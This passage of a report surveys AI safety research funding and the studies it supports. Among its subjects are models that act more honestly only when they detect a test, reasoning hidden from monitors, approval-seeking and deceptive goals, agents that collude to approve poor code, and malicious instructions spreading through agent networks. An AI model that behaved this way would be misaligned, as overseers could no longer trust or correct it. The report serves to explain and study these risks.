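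A clean chain of thought, however, could mean either that the model has lost the knowledge or that it has stopped writing it down. The low accuracy of the final answers favors the first explanation, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether an attacker or further training could bring the knowledge back. A later paper, *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), studies how measurements of unlearning in reasoning models can mislead. The funded project will need a test that distinguishes lost knowledge from unstated knowledge, and that test could remain useful for longer than the unlearning method itself.

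### Models that notice a test, and models that argue backwards

The project "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models" is named after a factory near Chicago where, according to a famous but disputed account, workers became more productive because researchers were watching them. The equivalent in AI safety is a model that behaves well only in tests.

Schmidt Sciences probably gave this grant to Thilo Hagendorff. The University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving are funding Hagendorff's research on deception in AI agents and on detecting when reasoning models recognize that they are being tested. It doesn't specify which funder is paying for which subject.

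Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff published a study of the second subject in 2026. They gave eight reasoning models 500 items from each of four benchmarks, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they may be taking a test. The team compared answers that followed such a remark with answers to the same question given without one. They also inserted such remarks into chains that had none, and removed them from chains that contained them.

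The remarks made little difference. Where they occurred naturally, the answers shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points. Inserting one about a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect, but inserting one at the start moved 11.3% of the political answers towards taking no position. The team concluded that models may settle on an answer early, before a later remark about being tested can change it.

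*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, calls the evidence mixed. It cites another study in which such remarks made one of the same models, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a different benchmark. In a third study, researchers trained models on documents describing how safety tests work, and the models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. Counting remarks in the chain of thought can't reveal this unstated awareness. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* looks for it in the models' internal activity and reports that reasoning models sometimes change their behavior when they detect a test. The reassuring result from Hagendorff's team covers openly stated awareness in eight models, and the effect of unstated awareness, which is more worrying, remains an open question.

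Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington received $300,000 to study motivated reasoning, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). In motivated reasoning, people start from the conclusion they want and look for arguments to support it. In a well-known experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the same table of numbers, labeled either as a trial of a skin cream or as a study of gun control. People who were good at mathematics read the skin-cream table more accurately than others. They read the gun-control table much more accurately when the correct reading suited their politics.

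A reasoning model that did this would produce a long and persuasive argument for an answer it had already chosen, and the argument would be unfaithful even if every sentence in it were true. The April 2026 notice of Caliskan's award gives no results. Other research suggests that the human pattern may not fully apply to models. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated experiments of this kind on language models and found that the models did not respond as people had.

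### Will reasoning stay readable?

One question in the call was whether chains of thought would stay faithful and monitorable as developers used more reinforcement learning. The question was well timed, since four months later *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) urged developers to invest in monitoring and warned that it might be fragile. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper.

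The early measurements were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and easier still when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only the model's actions and final answers. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. These results answer much of the question in one project's title, "Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?", at least for the models OpenAI tested. No published result can yet be tied to the project itself.

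This may not last. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 100 of 1,000 training tasks and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. If its developer then penalizes reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can learn either to take fewer shortcuts or to mention fewer. If it then takes 90 and mentions 20, a monitor that reads the reasoning would detect 75% fewer shortcuts, although the model takes only 10% fewer and the number it leaves unmentioned has risen from 20 to 70.

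Companies competing on price or speed may also give up some readable reasoning to save computation. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computation while answering, an expense OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

A company can also show outsiders only a model's answers, which reveal less than its reasoning. *Lie to Me* reports that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but not in their answers.

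Developers may be able to train models directly to produce readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), published in October by researchers outside the program, describes extra training that made a reasoning model easier to monitor. On three safety benchmarks, monitors that read the model's chain of thought became better at predicting whether its final answer would be safe. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would hold in a model that can do most of its reasoning without writing it down.

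### Results due by early 2027

If the projects started on schedule, they will finish between July 2026 and March 2027. Some may be running late, since the notices from Stuttgart and Washington appeared only in February and April 2026. Most of the cohort's findings will therefore appear about two years or more after o1's release.

The five projects on readable reasoning will probably produce results soon enough to be useful if the leading models still reason in words. A five-year project begun in 2025 would report in 2030, by which time developers might have moved to latent reasoning. A good test of faithfulness or monitorability published in early 2027 could still help a developer decide whether to change a training method, or help a regulator decide how far to trust a company's monitoring.

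Limited access to models' reasoning could reduce what these projects contribute. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary, so the API credits that came with the grants are little use for studying whether the raw text is faithful. The experiments at Ohio State and Michigan State, and those of Hagendorff's team, all used models that anyone can download. These are usually some months behind the best commercial models, so what university groups learn about readable reasoning may not hold for the leading companies' newest models.

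Projects that offer fixes have a different time limit, because developers are working on the same problems with far more computing power. The Ohio State method became public within months, yet it did little to improve how a newer model handled conflicting instructions. It is still useful for its gains against jailbreaks and for its training examples, which other researchers can reuse. Eighteen months is already a long time for a fix of this kind, and the longer grants that Schmidt Sciences offered in 2026 would suit it even less.

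## February 2026: larger grants and a turn towards misalignment

The program's third call covered a much wider range of research than its second and offered far larger grants. It opened on February 18, 2026, according to Granted AI, and closed on May 17, with decisions due that summer. Schmidt Sciences offered two tiers of funding per project, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million, both for one to three years. Elsewhere, the call gives the top figure as "$5M+", so the limit may have been flexible.

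Schmidt Sciences' *AI Safety Science* put the limits of the 2025 call at $500,000 and 18 months, or about $333,000 a year. The lower tier's limit of $1 million over three years works out to the same annual amount, so a group that took the full three years would gain time but no extra staff. The upper tier allowed for larger teams, since $5 million, after 10% overhead, would pay for 15 researchers at $100,000 a year for three years.

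Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious upper-tier proposals and preferred collaborations between several laboratories. It wanted applicants to study a few core questions in depth rather than touch on many. In the upper tier, it gave priority to projects that were a primary focus for the lead investigator, which should discourage well-known professors from lending their names to large projects they have little time for.

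No awards from this call had become public by early December 2026. In September, Schmidt Sciences still listed only the 47 projects from the first two rounds. In mid-November, the news on its home page included the new AI2050 fellows and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities, but nothing about this call. This may not mean much, because some universities announced their awards from the 2025 call nine to eleven months after its first deadline. With the same delay, the first announcements from this round would come in early 2027. Until then, the only evidence is what Schmidt Sciences asked for, which may differ from what it funds, since its choices in the first round did not strictly follow its agenda.

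Interpretability had its own pilot call, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years. UCSC's *Open call* (2026) gives the deadline as May 26. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that detect deception by language models or steer models away from it, and the tools had to outperform methods that don't look inside the model. It also welcomed evidence that ordinary retraining works better. Signs of progress could lead to a much larger investment, which favors research that produces early results.

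### Why a model learns the wrong goal

The 2024 agenda was about testing and did not use the word "misalignment". The first of the 2026 agenda's three aims is to explain and forecast misalignment. Schmidt Sciences uses "goal" to mean whatever a system reliably steers towards in different situations, especially under pressure or in unfamiliar conditions. This definition does not assume that the system wants anything. The behavior could come from planning, crude rules of thumb or a role that a prompt assigned. One task for researchers is to find out which, and when the idea of a goal helps to predict behavior.

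A model can learn the wrong goal in two main ways. In misspecification, the model learns the objective the developer stated, but that objective differs from what the developer wants. Suppose a shop wants good customer service and trains an assistant to earn high ratings. Customers give the highest ratings when the assistant promises a refund, so it learns to promise refunds that the shop will not pay.

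Underspecification occurs when several rules satisfy the objective equally well during training. Suppose a developer trains an email assistant on 10,000 requests, all from the owner of the inbox, and rewards it for carrying them out. "Obey the owner" and "obey any instruction in the inbox" would both score 100%, and the difference would show only when a stranger emailed an instruction. Which rule the model learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences for some solutions over others that come from its design and training.

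The two problems need different remedies. Training the email assistant on another 10,000 requests from its owner would still reward both rules equally, but adding a few hundred emails from strangers and rewarding it for ignoring their instructions could favor one over the other. The shop has to change what it rewards, because more training on the same ratings would only strengthen the habit.

Both problems often occur together. One of Schmidt Sciences' own examples is a model that learns to seek users' approval instead of being helpful. If graders judge 99 answers in 100 correctly but prefer a pleasing mistake in the other case, a model that seeks approval and one that tries to help would behave identically in the 99 cases. The approval seeker would earn more reward in the remaining case, so training would favor it slightly. After release, users may ask many more questions of the kind that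 graders misjudge.

Researchers also need to distinguish a wrong goal from ordinary error. If the shop's assistant were merely confused about refunds, perhaps half of its false statements would favor the customer. If 95 out of 100 did, it would more likely be pursuing approval. Schmidt Sciences wants to find patterns like this, and to detect the stand-in goal inside the network before it causes harm. It also wants to know what causes "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely.

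The forecasting part of this aim returns to the 2024 question of whether scaling laws can predict safety. Schmidt Sciences now wants to know how risks change with inference-time compute and with the software and tools around a model, as well as with its size. It also hopes to find measurements during training that predict later failures. Answers to these questions would be useful to developers almost immediately. Understanding why networks favor one solution over another could take far longer, but that understanding might remain valid for many generations of models.

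### Three demands on an evaluation

The second aim is to develop better measurements and to improve models in ways that still work in new conditions. Schmidt Sciences wants every safety evaluation to have construct validity and predictive validity, and to remain useful once developers train towards it.

Construct validity, or whether a test measures what its makers say it measures, is hard to establish for a property such as honesty, which researchers have to infer from behavior, much as psychologists infer anxiety. Psychologists check whether a test agrees with other measures of the same property and differs from measures of other things. A test of honesty that asked about obscure historical facts would do badly on the second check because it would largely measure knowledge. A model that did not know the facts would give false answers without deceiving anyone.

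Predictive validity means that a test's score predicts behavior in real use, for example in a hospital or a school. A test can have it without construct validity. Suppose today's larger models happen to be more honest with users than the smaller ones. A vocabulary test would then predict honesty fairly well, because larger models also know more words, but it would stop doing so once a company released a large, dishonest model. Schmidt Sciences therefore has good reason to ask for both kinds of validity if it wants tests that will keep working on new models.

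The last demand arises because developers optimize for a test once it is published. Even choosing between versions of a model can distort a score. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions that all deceive users 5% of the time, and tests each on 1,000 questions. By chance, the best version will score about 3.7% on average. The developer can then announce that deception fell by a quarter, although the chosen version is no more honest than the others. A second test with new questions would reveal the error, because that version would score about 5% again.

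Training towards a test is harder to detect. A model trained on scenarios about dishonest selling may learn to be honest only in conversations that resemble those scenarios, and new questions of the same kind would not reveal this. Schmidt Sciences asks for "strategy-proof" evaluations, which stay valid even when someone optimizes against them. It also wants researchers to account for information that developers have and evaluators lack, such as how many versions a company tested before it reported a score.

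### A deception test that fails in real use

A test can meet the first demand and still mislead the people who rely on it. In its pilot call on interpretability, Schmidt Sciences defines deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 scenarios in which a model sells a defective product. The team first asks the model about each defect five times in a neutral setting, and keeps only the scenarios in which every answer is correct. The team then gives the model a sales target, has a simulated customer ask about the defect, and counts a denial as deception.

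The team checks its interpretation with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When the model denies a defect, the probe usually shows that it still represents the defect as real. Human readers agree with the scoring, and the results are only weakly related to the models' general knowledge. This is good evidence that the test detects deception rather than ignorance.

Now suppose model A suspects a test in 90% of the scenarios. It deceives the customer 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it does not. Its score is

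0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 20% = 2.9%

With real customers, it suspects a test only 5% of the time, so its rate of deception is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 19%

Model B never recognizes a test and deceives customers 5% of the time, both in tests and in real use. Model A appears more honest in the test, at 2.9% against 5%, but in real use it deceives customers almost four times as often as B. Multiplying every score by the same correction would not help, because the error depends on how well each model recognizes tests.

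The distinction between the two kinds of validity is useful in practice because the two demands call for different evidence. The team could establish in the laboratory that its test detected real acts of deception, but it has to observe the model at work to learn whether the score predicts anything. One could reasonably object that if "deceptiveness" means a lasting tendency that a model has in every setting, the test did not measure it properly and fails the first demand as well. Schmidt Sciences' use of the term "latent traits" suggests this meaning.

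That evidence is hard to collect. If experts audited 500 of model A's real conversations about defects, they could estimate its rate of deception to within about 3.4 percentage points. But the conversations belong to the company and its customers, and a university team may never see them. Validating the test would also take more than one model, and even with ten, a correlation of 0.6 between test scores and real behavior could plausibly be chance. The team might have to score models as companies release them, wait for people to use them and then collect the results. A three-year grant suits that kind of study much better than a 12-month one.

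Schmidt Sciences now applies these demands to applicants, listing benchmark proposals "without a credible validity argument" among those that are usually not competitive. This is a marked change from the first round, in which about ten of the 27 projects were mainly about measurement. A proposal like OpenAgentSafety would now need to argue that its scores should predict accidents in real offices, though the evidence could come later.

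### Changing what a model learns

Developers have many ways to improve a model's behavior, most of which they apply after its main training. Schmidt Sciences says these methods often change only a model's surface behavior and fail in new or hostile situations. It wants interventions that change what models learn as well as what they say.

Researchers could tell the difference by testing the shop's assistant on subjects its extra training didn't cover. Suppose the training covers refunds but not delivery, and reduces false promises about refunds from 30% to 1%. If it weakened the habit of seeking approval, false promises about delivery dates should also become rarer. If they stay at 25%, the assistant has probably learned a rule about refunds. A fall to 5% would be encouraging, but refunds and delivery are similar subjects, so a careful team would also test a less familiar situation, such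 as an angry customer who threatens to leave.

Researchers can't easily show that a fix removed a hidden goal if they don't know which goal the model had. Schmidt Sciences therefore also wants "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a known fault, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. A team can then check whether a test finds the fault and whether a fix removes it. But a planted fault may be easier to find and remove than one that developed during normal training.

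The 2026 agenda includes the new safety methods that Schmidt Sciences had postponed in 2024, but excludes filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, as well as engineering meant for immediate use in products. A developer could install a filter within weeks, while a method that reliably changed a model's goals might take years to find.

### Supervising a more capable system

The third aim concerns AI systems whose supervisors can't reliably check their work. Schmidt Sciences says people already use AI for tasks they can't fully verify, and expects the gap to widen. The problem also arises in training, where graders who can't recognize a good answer will sometimes reward a bad one, which is a form of misspecification.

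Scalable oversight, which Schmidt Sciences calls amplified oversight, is a group of methods that let weaker supervisors judge stronger systems. Some divide a hard task into parts that a person can check. In another method, debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them.

A simple example shows why debate might work. One model claims to know the total of 1,024 numbers, and a second model disputes it. The first must give separate totals for the two halves of the list. If the claim is false, at least one of those totals is also false, and the second model points to it. They then divide that half in the same way. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has checked ten additions and one number, instead of the 1,023 additions needed to total the whole list.

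The argument is sound for sums if the second model can find the false half and reports it honestly. It is less clear that the method works for a medical diagnosis or a plan for a company, because these may not divide into parts that a judge can check. A skilled debater might also win with a persuasive falsehood, and mathematics alone can't establish how often this would happen with real judges.

According to Schmidt Sciences, most research on these methods has been theoretical, but models are now capable enough for meaningful experiments. Researchers can create a gap by letting two models read a long document that the judge never sees. Suppose the judge answers 60% of questions about it correctly without help and 81% after a debate, while the debaters alone get 95%. The debate has then closed

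(81 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 60%

of the gap. By repeating this with stronger debaters, the team can find out where the method begins to fail. But a judge who has not read a document differs from one who could not understand it, so success in the experiment would not guarantee success with a system that reasons better than any person.

Using several AI judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three judges each err independently 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If all three come from the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Schmidt Sciences therefore wants methods that work despite shared errors. It also wants research on how weaker supervisors can control stronger systems after release.

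The same aim includes risks from groups of agents, which the program also pursued through a joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders. Agents might learn to cooperate against their supervisors. For example, if one agent writes code, another reviews it, and both are rewarded for finishing quickly, the reviewer could learn to approve poor code while the two appear to work well together. Other risks would develop slowly, such as competition that wears down agents' habits of cooperation, and a test lasting a few hours could miss these risks.

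### The two agendas side by side

Between 2024 and 2026, Schmidt Sciences relaxed several exclusions and made others more precise.

| Subject or term | 2024 agenda | 2026 agenda and call |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and benchmarks | Included, as the main subject | Included, with an argument for their validity |
| Causes of misalignment | Not mentioned | Included |
| New methods for making models safer | Excluded for the time being | Included if they generalize; filters and similar safeguards excluded |
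| Oversight of more capable systems | Not mentioned | Included |
| Groups of agents | Included | Included, in much more detail |
| Red-teaming | Excluded | Ad hoc attacks excluded unless tied to the basic science of robustness |
| Interpretability | Not mentioned | Excluded as the sole subject; separate pilot call |
| Conventional formal verification | Excluded | Not on the list of exclusions |
| Catastrophic risk | Excluded | Direct tests of dangerous capabilities excluded if they need security clearance or dangerous materials |
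| Policy and governance | Excluded | Excluded |
| Grant length | Not stated | 1 to 3 years |
| Maximum award | Not stated; 27 projects shared $10 million | $1 million in the lower tier; $5 million or more in the upper |

The new wording on catastrophic risk allows universities to propose general methods for predicting rare disasters, or for showing how much confidence a capability test deserves, as long as the work does not require handling pathogens or secret information. This largely removes the earlier conflict between the program's interest in capability thresholds and its refusal to fund research on the risks behind them.

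### Longer horizons or more experiments?

These changes can be read as a move towards long-horizon research. The longest grants doubled from 18 months to three years, and the largest grew tenfold. Schmidt Sciences argues that large, ambitious projects need time as well as computing and expertise, and that the field needs sustained support for them more than it needs incremental work. Several of the exclusions rule out projects with quick practical uses. Some of the new questions, such as what counts as misalignment or why a network learns one rule instead of another, have no obvious end date.

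The other reading is that the questions became easier to test by experiment. Schmidt Sciences' call describes oversight this way. It asks for experiments that show when proposed methods succeed or fail, and says the funder was considering grouping those projects together to speed up empirical progress. The same reading applies to misalignment. In 2019 theorists described how training might produce a model that pursues an objective of its own, which they called mesa-optimization. Schmidt Sciences now wants researchers to study how goals form inside real networks. It also points out that released models already flatter users, deceive them and exploit mistakes in their instructions, so researchers can start this work without waiting for future systems.

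The experimental reading explains the choice of subjects better. Schmidt Sciences wants to know which theoretical predictions about inductive biases hold in practice, and it warns applicants against vague promises to "explore" a subject. They have to describe concrete activities and say what the field would learn if the project failed. Experimenters can usually say this in advance, and mathematicians can too if a failed proof would probably yield a counterexample, but often a failed proof gives only a better sense of the problem's difficulty.

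The larger grants are also weaker evidence of patience than they seem. Three years would still not cover most doctorates, and a team could request $5 million for a single year. Much of the extra money would pay for more people and computing. For a theorist who needed one postdoc for six years, the upper tier would be far too large and its time limit too short.

But experiments on current models can still serve a long-term purpose if their results carry over to more capable ones. Suppose debate closes 60% of the gap in today's experiments, and that figure falls slowly and predictably as the debaters improve. Developers could then estimate when to stop relying on debate. If stronger debaters instead suddenly learned to fool their judges, the earlier results would give developers false confidence, and researchers would need a theory of when debate favors the truth. Schmidt Sciences asks what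 evidence would justify relying on a test outside the conditions in which researchers tried it. Answering this may require both theory and experiment, and the 2026 awards will give the first indication of how the program intends to divide its money between them.

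## July 2025 to December 2026: joint funds and other AI safety funders

Schmidt Sciences also pays for safety research through funds it shares with governments, companies and other philanthropies. The largest of these, the Alignment Project, funds more theoretical research than the first two rounds of the AI Safety Science program did.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project's first partners included Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and ARIA. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later, bringing total funding to £27 million by February 2026.

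That month AISI announced the first 60 awards, an average of £450,000 each if they used the whole fund. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so about one in 13 succeeded. AISI shortlisted 101 applications, and its researchers helped those teams improve their proposals. Separate reviewers then assessed the proposals.

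The fund grouped its questions by academic discipline so that a mathematician or an economist could find problems in familiar terms. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists them roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argued that outside researchers should pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

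Several awards fit that description. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are studying a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. Developers can't predict which of many possible solutions today's training methods will reach. This method might let them steer training away from misaligned solutions.

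The grants are short for such subjects. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the fund had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and longer-term benefits. But it recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI paid for them directly. It normally paid monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones. A questioner at an applicants' webinar pointed out that starting within two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit anyone. A mathematician with a six-month grant would do best to continue a project already well under way.

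### Checking an AI's work with a few human judgments

In July 2026, five months after the awards, MIT computer scientists Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) released *How to Avoid Debate*, a theoretical paper on how a person could check a long piece of work by an AI while making only a few judgments. They acknowledge support from the Alignment Project.

Suppose an AI reviews a huge archive for a lawsuit. A written procedure specifies 10,000 questions that a lawyer would have to answer about the documents, and how to combine the answers into a conclusion. Some of the later questions depend on earlier answers. The lawyer has no time for 10,000 questions, so the AI answers them all as it expects the lawyer would. One version of the method then has three steps:

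1. The AI sends a short digital fingerprint of its full list of questions and answers. It can't change an answer later without changing the fingerprint.
2. The AI uses a standard cryptographic technique to prove that the procedure, applied to those answers, leads to the conclusion it reported. Checking this proof takes far less work than repeating the procedure.
3. A computer picks a few hundred questions at random. The AI reveals its answers to them, and the lawyer answers the same questions. If any answers differ, the lawyer rejects the conclusion.

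By the 3/n rule, an AI that answers more than 1% of the questions falsely has at least about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 random checks. Chen and colleagues call a procedure robust if changing such a small share of the answers can't change the conclusion. If the procedure is robust, an AI that gives few enough false answers to escape the checks can't use those answers to reach a false conclusion. The lawyer needs to answer about 300 questions whether the full list has 10,000 or 10 million.

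Computer scientists have known since the 1980s how a weak checker can verify the work of a powerful machine. But the classic methods require a complete mathematical description of the task, and nobody has one for a lawyer's judgment, so theorists turned to debate between two AIs. Debate works only if the AIs are equally capable and one of them tells the truth. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid those assumptions.

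They had to assume robustness instead. Other researchers had already proved that no method of this kind can work for every procedure, because a conclusion may depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues' example of a long legal contract shows how demanding robustness is. If a contract is acceptable only when all 10,000 of its passages are sound, 300 random checks would miss a single bad passage 97% of the time.

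They suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against human error, but it would not solve the problem with the contract. With five people judging each passage, the AI could still hide the bad passage by misreporting three of the 50,000 answers.

A second version of the method needs only one question if a polynomial of fairly low degree can represent the source of the answers. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false set of answers differs from the true one almost everywhere, and checking one random point will almost certainly expose it. If d is one million and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, the chance of missing the false answers is below 1 in 10³². People can convert any fixed database into this form, but nobody knows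 how to do this for human judgment.

In October, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, returned to two debaters and looked more closely at fragile conclusions. In their example, one AI, Alice, argues that a claim is true because most published papers support it. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do, and in fact no more than half do, then at least one-sixth of all the papers are ones Alice has misreported. The other AI, Bob, picks a paper at random from those Alice says are supportive, and has a chance of at least

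(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

of exposing a false report. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false report could decide the matter, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Alice loses the debate for relying on such a narrow majority.

The savings grow when each paper's reliability also depends on further evidence. With three layers of 99 items each, a full search would cover 970,299 items. Bob's chance of finding a lie in one pass is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so repeating the debate a few hundred times would very likely expose it. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking for answers. Further progress will require assumptions about how people make judgments, and psychologists may be better placed than mathematicians to test them.

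These theorems will stay true whatever AI systems people build, so the research is very durable. How soon it will be useful is much harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues say it is still an open question which real tasks are robust and whether their methods would be efficient in practice. They also assume that someone can write down the procedure for the AI to follow. With the most advanced systems, people may want to check work they don't know how to do, and the theory doesn't yet cover that.

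The Alignment Project also paid for economic theory. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies an AI that can hide abilities but can't fake ones it lacks. In its simplified model, pre-release tests can screen out misaligned systems if more capable systems are better aligned, but are useless if more capable systems are worse aligned.

### How much of this does Schmidt Sciences pay for?

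When it joined the fund, Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced that the coalition would give out up to $20 million, with up to $1.3 million per project, but gave no figure for its own share. OpenAI and CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, did publish their contributions. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR's money went to four Canadian projects, each funded at $165,000 for one year, with a possible second. One project will adapt statistical tools for rare events to language models. Five-nines (99.999%) reliability is hard to demonstrate because failures at that level are so rare.

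CIFAR's example also shows that a partner's money can go to particular projects. UK AISI told applicants that each university would sign an agreement with its project's funder or funders. Schmidt Sciences may therefore have paid mostly for theory, mostly for experiments, or for a mix of both.

The Alignment Project is still the clearest way for Schmidt Sciences' safety money to reach long-horizon theoretical work. Only about five of the 47 projects in the AI Safety Science program's first two rounds seem to rely heavily on theory. AI2050 also supports theorists, such as Alex Damian, for up to three years. Outsiders can't tell whether more Schmidt Sciences money reaches theory through AI2050 or the Alignment Project without knowing how much it gave to the latter.

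Some researchers appear in both programs. Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, who received grants in the AI Safety Science program's first round, advise the Alignment Project. One of the 60 awards went to LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, for an AI system that checks its own hypotheses and has as little tendency as possible to act on its own. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the joint fund adds less variety than one might expect from its long list of backers.

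Schmidt Sciences may not be able to support theory through UK AISI's fund for much longer. In February 2026, AISI promised another round for that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. By then, several members of the team that ran the fund had helped start Resolution, a nonprofit that does theoretical research itself.

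### Safety among agents with different owners

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org in a call for research on how to ensure safety when millions of agents, built and deployed by many different people and companies, interact. Schmidt Sciences manages the call. Most groups of agents today work for one owner, who can monitor them all and shut them down. The funders excluded solutions that depend on such an owner.

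A simple calculation shows why testing agents one at a time might not be enough. Suppose each agent exchanges messages with 20 others. When an agent receives a malicious instruction from another agent, it obeys and passes the instruction on 4% of the time. One compromised agent then compromises 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 others on average, and a typical attack dies out after reaching about

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents

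Suppose an update raises each agent's failure rate from 4% to 6%. Each compromised agent then compromises 1.2 others on average. In a large network with random contacts, about a third of attacks would keep spreading until they reached roughly 30% of agents. A test of one agent would show only the two-point rise.

The funders want to know when such sudden changes occur in real networks, and how they depend on the number and variety of agents and the connections between them. They also want to know when a group starts to behave like a single agent, with goals or abilities that none of its members has. Other parts of the call cover agents' identities and reputations, and ways to trace a failure to the agent that caused it.

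The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners particularly emphasize building realistic test environments, because without them researchers can't easily compare results. Applicants have to balance realism against scale. A simulation of a million agents may be affordable only with small models, which may not behave like the leading ones.

My network example would be unlikely to win a grant as it stands.

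The call excludes toy systems unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents, and it excludes purely conceptual work. Theorists can apply, for instance with a formal definition of collective agency, but they need a practical way to measure it. The stylized model by Bergemann and colleagues would face the same obstacle. This call is therefore much closer to near-term empirical work than the Alignment Project is.

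Applications closed on August 8, 2026, and the Cooperative AI Foundation expected the funders to notify applicants that autumn. It was still unclear in early December whether they had made any awards.

### Other funders and the comparison

The industry-backed AI Safety Fund, which Schmidt Sciences also supported, announced more than $5 million for 11 grantees in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum does not state the size of Schmidt Sciences' gift.

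Schmidt Sciences also supports some groups outside universities. It was among the main backers of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does its own safety research, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The $30 million figure covers 2025 commitments from all of FAR.AI's funders.

Coefficient Giving funded university researchers to do this kind of work well before the program existed. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $16.6 million in funding in April 2022. The recipients included Roger Grosse, later an AI2050 fellow, and Surya Ganguli, who now has an Alignment Project award.

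Coefficient Giving's largest grants now go to specialized nonprofits. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, has a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. In July 2026, Resolution announced a grant with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

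The grant is 16 times the budget of the program's first round and more than four times that of the whole Alignment Project. It is largely a bet on theory. Resolution wants to prove that a method such as debate would make unsafe behavior acceptably rare, given enough training and certain assumptions about how training works. It does not expect to prove this for actual neural networks, so it will also run experiments and try to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It hopes that AI can speed up the theory enough to matter within a few years.

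ARIA's Safeguarded AI has a longer horizon. In the program's founding document, Dalrymple says that AISI's work informs policy directly, while ARIA's fundamental research could open up new approaches to safety in 3 to 10 years. The main idea is a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI act only if there is a proof that the risk is low enough. An AI controlling an electricity grid, for example, would need a proof, based on a mathematical model of the grid, that the probability of a blackout stayed below a set limit.

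| Funder and date | Award size | Grant length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Science program, February 2025 | About $370,000 on average | Not stated | Testing the safety of AI systems |
| AI Safety Science program, March 2025 | Up to $500,000 | 12 to 18 months | Reasoning models |
| AI Safety Science program, February 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more | 1 to 3 years | Causes of misalignment, evaluation and oversight |
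| Alignment Project, UK AISI, August 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | 6 to 24 months | Alignment and control, from pure theory to experiments |
| Multi-agent call, Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 2 years | Agents with different owners |
| AI Safety Fund, Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | More than $450,000 on average | Not stated | Biosecurity, cybersecurity and agents |
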